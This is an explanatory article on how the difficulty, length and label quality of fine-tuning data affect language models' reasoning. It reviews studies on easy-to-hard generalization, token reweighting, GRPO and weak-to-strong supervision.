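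Liu and colleagues made two starting models by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on short problems, with 2 to 6 operations for the weaker model and 2 to 8 for the stronger one. They then tuned each model on problems that all had the same number of operations, varying that number between runs, and tested it on problems with 2 to 20. The best difficulty again rose with the amount of data, and it was higher for the stronger starting model.

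Splitting the test by difficulty showed two different failures. After training on easy problems with 6 operations, the model had learned those problems well and improved on easy tests, but it got worse on hard tests, which required longer chains of operations. After training on too few problems with 14 operations, it got worse at every level, including on problems it could solve before. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had not properly learned even the 14-operation problems and had forgotten some of its earlier skill. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve results on hard tests, while extra easy problems added little.

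Harder problems can fix the first failure but would make the second worse, and an average over all difficulty levels can't distinguish the two.

### What the bound proves

Liu and colleagues explain the tradeoff with a bound from PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits how badly a trained model can do on examples it has not seen. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{test}}] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_S] + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C \cdot \mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})$$

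The left side is the average loss on test problems, and *C* is the largest loss any example can have. The right side has three terms:

- The *training error* is the average loss on the *n* training examples.
- The *generalization term* limits how much worse the model may do on new problems of the same kind. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π_pre and π_train, the distributions of the model's parameters before and after tuning, and shrinks as *n* grows.
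- The *mismatch term* measures how far the training problems differ from the test problems. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Suppose hard data require a larger change to the model but match the test better. The table uses invented values, with *C* = 1, no training error, and the logarithms and constants left out.

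| Invented data | Change to the model (KL) | Mismatch | Bound, 1,000 examples | Bound, 128,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Hard | 800 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

With 1,000 examples, the bound is lower for the easy data, and with 128,000 it is lower for the hard data. The two bounds are equal at 5,625 examples. A stronger base model might need less change to learn the hard problems, which would lower that number.

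However, the bound doesn't prove that harder data must increase the generalization term. The table relies on this assumption, which Liu and colleagues call their interpretation, based on the idea that a harder task requires the model to absorb more new information. A hard problem that combines skills the model already has might need only a small change. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the difficulty that minimizes it may not minimize the loss.

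The mismatch term also fits the arithmetic experiment poorly. A training set of only 6-operation problems covers one of the test's 19 levels, so its total variation distance from the test is 18/19, or about 0.95. A set of only 14-operation problems has the same distance, so the formula can't explain why one transfers better to hard tests than the other. Explaining that requires a distance measure that treats 14 operations as closer to 16 than 6 operations are. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the tradeoff than the bound is.

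### Solution length and the number of updates

Solution length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and it also changes how much text the model trains on. In Liu and colleagues' grid, an example from the hardest band has at least 16 times as many tokens as one from the easiest, so training on 8,000 of the hardest examples takes at least as much computation as training on 128,000 of the easiest. The grid is useful for a builder with a fixed number of examples, but one with a fixed amount of computation has to compare many short solutions with a few long ones, which makes easy data more attractive.

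Length can matter even when difficulty stays the same. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025) compared sets of 300 equally difficult problems with solutions of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens. It concludes that length affects performance more than difficulty does, and that joining several problems together can work as well as finding harder ones. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports evidence that accuracy is highest at an intermediate length, which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Liu and colleagues, however, found that stronger models could use longer examples. Both findings can hold if a stronger model needs less reasoning for the same problem but can learn from harder problems. Comparing lengths alone can't separate these effects.

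The repeats with loss and failure rate make it unlikely that length explains the whole pattern. But harder problems in the OpenMath data had longer solutions, so sorting by failure rate doesn't remove the effect of length. Comparing easy and hard problems with solutions of equal length would remove it.

Comparisons between data sizes have a similar problem, because the number of updates changes too. Every run in the grid went through its data once, in batches of 64, so the smallest training sets gave the model about 16 updates and the largest gave it 2,000. Some of the apparent benefit of more hard examples may come from the extra updates. Liu and colleagues report that the training loss had converged in all their experiments, which is evidence against this explanation. Still, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that several passes through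 a small set of long solutions worked much better than one pass through a larger set when the number of updates was fixed.

Dang, Just and Jia show that the number of training passes can also change which data look best. They used the same 12,000 mathematics problems for five student models, with solutions to each problem from two larger models. They trained one copy of each student on the solutions to which it assigned the highest probability, and another copy on those to which it assigned the lowest. The table shows average accuracy over ten tests, using the best checkpoint for each test.

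| Student | Most probable, 1 pass | Least probable, 1 pass | Most probable, 5 passes | Least probable, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.8% | 13.3% | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 18.7% | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

After one pass over the training data, every student model did better with solutions close to its own writing. After five passes, the two largest did slightly better with distant solutions, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. These differences are too small to show that distant solutions are better, but the earlier disadvantage had clearly disappeared. The smallest student still did much worse with distant solutions and tended to repeat itself. The students' developers also trained them differently, so size may not be the only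 cause.

This may help explain why LIMO could succeed with so few hard examples. LIMO trained a strong 32-billion-parameter model for 15 passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues made one pass with models of at most 7 billion parameters. However, LIMO's learning rate was a tenth of theirs, so comparing the number of passes overstates the difference in training.

### Reweighting tokens instead of selecting data

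A builder can also keep all the data and change how strongly the model learns from each token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives it:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

*p*_t is the probability of the target token, and sg means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The gradient on the target token's raw score has size 1 − *p*_t in ordinary tuning and *p*_t(1 − *p*_t) in DFT. DFT therefore reduces it from 0.1 to 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, but from 0.999 to about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.001. Under DFT, the gradient is largest for tokens with probability 0.5.

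Wu, Zhou and colleagues justify this weighting by showing that ordinary tuning is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards the model for matching the target exactly, with larger rewards for less probable targets. They argue that this makes the model concentrate on rare tokens and harms its general skill, and multiplying by the probability cancels the effect.

They trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over five tests. Three of the results were:

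| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

On AIME 2024, ordinary tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. Part of DFT's overall gain may come from the test settings. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, which often picks less probable tokens, and DFT raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. Comparing greedy answers would show how much of the gain remains without sampling.

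On the factual questions in Natural Questions, ordinary tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If a model gives the correct answer a tiny probability, DFT hardly teaches it that answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues warn that models trained with DFT may also learn little from hard examples.

Liu and colleagues' tests on arithmetic support that warning. DFT was less sensitive to difficulty than ordinary tuning and did better when the problems were too hard for the amount of data. As the data grew, its gains levelled off sooner and ordinary tuning overtook it. Liu and colleagues gave DFT a learning rate one-fifth that of ordinary tuning, which may account for some of its stability. DFT therefore looks most useful when a builder has a small set of hard reasoning problems and can't get more or easier ones.

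### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

In instruction tuning, a model can train on a problem it never solves because someone else has written the solution, but reinforcement learning doesn't provide one. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and training favours those with a higher reward than the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all earn the same reward for correctness, so the model learns nothing about solving the problem.

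Problems that the model almost always fails are nearly as unhelpful. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. If the chance is 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) tested the effect of problem difficulty on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After a short round of instruction tuning, they trained the models with GRPO on problems from the MATH dataset, which has five difficulty levels. They trained one version of each model on all five levels and another on only levels 1 to 3.

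| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| All test problems | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Level 4 problems | 29.0% | 24.9% |
| Level 5 problems | 14.9% | 12.5% |

The model that never trained on hard problems solved them better than the copy trained on everything, with only about 45% as many training steps. To check whether shorter training explained the result, Yadav and colleagues trained another copy on a random sample of all five difficulty levels, the same size as the easier set. That copy did even worse than the one trained on everything, so the choice of problems seems to matter.

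Adding the hard problems lowered the smallest model's overall accuracy from 21.5% to 18.7% and made almost no difference for the 3-billion-parameter model (46.9% without them and 47.0% with them). Yadav and colleagues expect the trend to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they did not test any.

They suggest that hard problems add noise because correct answers are rare. Their reward included points for correct formatting, so a group of wrong answers could still push the model towards whichever was best formatted. It also gave extra credit for harder problems, which would make a rare lucky answer more influential. With a simpler reward, hard problems might waste computation without doing as much damage.

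These results show why a developer planning both stages may want a different set of problems for each. They don't establish a limit on difficulty for instruction tuning, where hard problems come with solutions.

### Choosing difficulty with small trial runs

Liu and colleagues could estimate the best difficulty for their arithmetic problems by fitting a simple model to the results, but they leave an efficient method for real data as an open problem. They suggest searching for it by experiment, as developers already do for other training settings. A builder could do this as follows:

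1. Sample the starting model's own answers to a few thousand problems and sort them into bands by pass rate. If most pass rates are zero, use the model's loss on the reference solutions instead.
2. Build a test set with the mix of difficulty that users will bring. Keep a second one for the final model, because repeated trials will favour settings that happen to suit the first.
3. Have the same teacher write all the solutions, and record their length in tokens.
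4. Train on each band at two or three sizes, along with a random mixture of all the bands. Keep the number of passes the same as in the planned final run.
5. Compare the results at each level of test difficulty as well as on average.
6. Repeat the best runs with the number of tokens matched, to check that longer solutions don't explain the result.

Suppose a builder has 64,000 examples available in each band and gets these invented results, in percentage points above or below the starting model:

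| Training problems (invented results) | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples | 16,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (pass rate 60–90%) | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| Middle (pass rate 20–60%) | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| Hard (pass rate below 20%) | −4 | +1 | +7 |

Someone who tested the bands with only 1,000 examples each would choose the easy band, which stops improving by 4,000. The middle band is best at 16,000, but the hard band is gaining faster and may overtake it before 64,000, so the builder should try both at 32,000 before deciding. The nine runs in the table together use 63,000 examples, so they take about as much compute as one pass through the final dataset if the solutions are equally long.

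With a few hundred test problems, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance, so the builder should repeat close comparisons with new random samples. If a run improves on easy tests but gets worse on hard ones, the builder should move to a harder band or mix one in. If it gets worse on all the tests, the problems are probably too hard for the amount of training. Before dropping them, the builder can try more passes through the same examples. Repetition takes only computation, while new hard problems also need correct solutions.

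## Training on examples easier than the model can handle

As models improve, more of the available training data is easier than what they can already do, partly because people can check only the easier problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that PhD students and graduates get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. Another reason is that the people who write the answers may know less than the model.

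How a dataset builder handles problems that people can't check changes the effect of the training data. Dropping them all leaves easy examples with correct answers, while keeping the hard problems with the best answers available means training on some wrong answers.

### Imitating someone who knows less

The imitation argument also applies when the model is more capable than the writer. Suppose a writer knows 60 of 100 answers and looks up the other 40, while the model can answer 95 without looking anything up. A model that imitates the writer perfectly will also look up those 40, even though it could answer at least 35 of them unaided. Similarly, a model that is better than the writer at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too often if it imitates the writer.

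The result is worse if the writer of the training examples makes mistakes. If the model learned in pretraining that Canberra is the capital of Australia but can predict that this writer would answer "Sydney", it gets a lower loss by answering "Sydney". Anyone testing the model would then underestimate its knowledge.

Unnecessary lookups are usually less dangerous than guesses because they waste time without adding false claims. But one dataset can teach both habits if, for example, its writer knows more than the model about medicine and less about arithmetic.

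This describes perfect imitation, and tuning on a small dataset may fall well short of that. Several experiments test whether easy examples limit a model's performance.

### Learning hard tasks from easy examples

Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B, a base model, either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

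$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions, and "Unsupervised" means the model was given no examples. If the model scores 50% without examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard examples, the share recovered is 80%.

| Test | Easy examples | Hard questions | Share recovered (95% interval) |
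|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% (±10) |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% (±59) |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% (±93) |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% (±60) |

The shares are high, but only the ARC result is precise. The other shares are noisy because they are calculated by dividing by a small gain. On the full set of MMLU questions, for instance, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%.

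These figures also come from putting eight to ten examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. When Hase and colleagues trained the model with LoRA on 160 examples, the share recovered stayed between 70% and 100% on three of the tests but was lower on GSM8K. A larger gap in difficulty also reduced the benefit. On college questions, the share was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones.

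Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge and skills the model already has, however hard the question is. This would explain how training on ten school questions can help a model with college physics without teaching it any college physics.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on written solutions to competition mathematics, treating levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained a reward model on the easy problems to judge each step of a solution, then used it to score the main model's attempts at hard problems during reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llemma, a base model specialised in mathematics.

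| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Instruction tuning on all problems | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Easy problems, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Adding hard problems to the tuning data helped only on the easy test problems. On the hard ones, the model trained only on easy data solved 39 of 262 and the model trained on all the data solved 36, which is no real difference. Because easy-only training sometimes did better, Sun and colleagues chose not to report the share of performance it recovered.

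They conclude that the ability to judge solutions carries over to hard problems better than the ability to write them. The table only weakly supports this, since with reinforcement learning the model solved just three more hard problems and 23 more easy ones. Their better evidence is that a vote among many sampled solutions, weighted by the reward model, beat a simple majority vote, and did so by more on the harder problems.

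### When models determine what is difficult

A study from late 2025 reached a less hopeful conclusion. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ignored human opinions of difficulty and used the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six test sets. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates questions and test-takers together:

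$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here θ_j is the ability of model *j* and β_i is the difficulty of question *i*. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each test set by difficulty into ten equal bins, tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes leaving the model worse than before tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range. Training on the hardest bin also often failed to help with easy questions.

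Part of the disagreement comes from how difficulty is measured. In Kordi and colleagues' data, questions from each school grade were spread almost evenly over the ten bins of model difficulty. A set of "easy" questions chosen by grade therefore includes many that models find hard, so a model trained on it gets some practice at hard questions. Other human measures were also unreliable. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH.

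But Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on the losses of four smaller models, and easy data still did well. Two other differences between the studies may matter more. First, Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, while Kordi and colleagues used models that had already been instruction-tuned, so there may have been little ability left for easy examples to elicit. Second, Kordi and colleagues compared training on easy data with no further training, while Hase and colleagues compared it with training on hard data. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any difficulty bin, so there was hardly any benefit for easy data to recover.

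Human difficulty is useful for judging which answers people can check, and model difficulty for predicting what training will achieve. But model difficulty averaged over thousands of models is not the same as relative difficulty, which is how hard an example is for the one model being trained.

The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler planning tasks. Every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder tasks. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, did best. This fits Liu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, in which supervised tuning on short problems made models worse at long ones.

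*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Training on grade-school problems gave final scores within two points of training on very hard ones, but a mixture of difficulties generally did better than either.

Another option is to make a hard problem easier without replacing it. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems for which the model produced no correct solutions and rewrote them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. The model solved some of these, and its correct solutions became the training data. It then solved 11% of the original problems when trained on four-option questions and 19% when trained on fill-in-the-blank questions. Some of this improvement could be memorization, because the model had seen the same problems and answers in another format,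 but its scores on a separate mathematics test also remained fairly robust.

### Unreliable labels on hard problems

Most of these experiments trained models on correct answers. A separate line of research, on training with hard problems whose answers are often wrong, began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. The weaker model stood in for a person supervising a more capable system.

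GPT-4 did better than the small model that supervised it. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers brought it close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that GPT-4 generalised correctly even to hard problems the small model had failed. However, plain fine-tuning left GPT-4 far short of its full ability, and Burns and colleagues studied imitation of the supervisor's mistakes, the failure in the Canberra example, as one of the main phenomena involved.

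Results in this field depend heavily on the baseline. The usual measure, "performance gap recovered", measures improvement over the weak supervisor. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures improvement over the student's score before this training, as Hase and colleagues do. In one of its experiments, the supervisor scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions and the student scored 73.8% before training. The student reached 74.7% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 81.2% when trained on correct ones. The weak labels therefore recovered 83% of the gap measured from the supervisor's score, but only 12% measured from the student's initial score.

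Uzunoğlu and colleagues then tried to keep only the reliable labels:

1. Have the small model answer questions from a related dataset that has correct answers.
2. Train a classifier to predict from the small model's internal state whether its answer is right.
3. Have the small model label the new questions, and keep the labels the classifier trusts most.
4. Tune the larger model on them.

| Student and task | Before tuning | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
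|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, multiple choice | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, multiple choice | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Training on trusted labels worked nearly as well as training on correct labels for multiple-choice questions. In chess, one student model scored well below the result for correct labels, and the other scored above it.

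The classifier also tended to pick easier puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked whether that alone explained the gain. They drew random weak labels from puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% from trusted labels, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%. Easier puzzles alone therefore can't explain the larger student's 44.1% with trusted labels. Correct labels alone can't either, since it scored only 39.9% with correct labels on random puzzles. Testing correct labels on a random set of equally easy puzzles would show whether the combination is enough.

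The filter requires correct answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the task's format changed. A builder who has no correct answers can use the strong model's own judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and beat training on crowd workers' preferences for Alpaca.

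*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows why such tests may be too optimistic. Given statements by politicians and other public figures, most of the methods tested sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Methods that learned from easy labelled examples had similar problems. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and simple classifiers rather than fine-tuning, so instruction tuning might behave differently. Their warning that methods can fail unnoticed still applies, because a builder without correct labels can't easily see that a method has learned the wrong thing.

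In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared their own results with those of AI agents on a task of choosing the better of two chat answers, using two small models. The human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a weak supervisor and correct labels. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% within five days. Several of the agents' methods gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with the strong model's internal signals. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be chance.

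*Allspark* (2026) describes several other recent methods, which transfer only what the weak model gained from its own training instead of copying its answers. One rewards the strong model for text that reinforcement learning made more probable in the weak model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simplified theoretical models and finds that adding weak labels can help or hurt. In some conditions the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels stays within a certain range, but in others more labels help once the student is large enough.

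### Choosing between easy examples and uncertain answers

Easy examples are the safer choice when many of the hard ones would be mislabeled. Hase and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on Llama-2-70B's internal states, assuming that hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy data gave better results even on hard questions. Easy data also did better more often than not when the budget was fixed and hard examples cost twice as much. Easy data are less likely to contain facts the model doesn't know, and Ghosal and colleagues found that tuning on well-known facts helped.

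The main risk of training on easy examples is that the model won't use its stronger abilities. Suppose a base model can correctly answer 70% of graduate chemistry questions. The available writers correctly answer 95% of undergraduate questions but only 60% of graduate ones. Their graduate answers are less accurate than the model's own, so the builder shouldn't use them as they are. Their undergraduate answers can teach the model to respond clearly, but give it little practice at long solutions. The builder could add graduate problems whose answers a program can check, and train the model on its own correct solutions.

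The builder should also check the training answers for habits that reflect the writers' limits. If a writer looks up a boiling point that the model reliably knows, the builder can remove the lookup from the answer, unless users need a source. An "I don't know" should stay only if the model doesn't know either.

To check whether easy data have held the model back, the builder can test the base model on hard problems, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and then test the tuned model on the same problems. If the tuned model does worse, the data or the training has suppressed an ability the base model had. A test set no harder than the training data would not reveal the loss.
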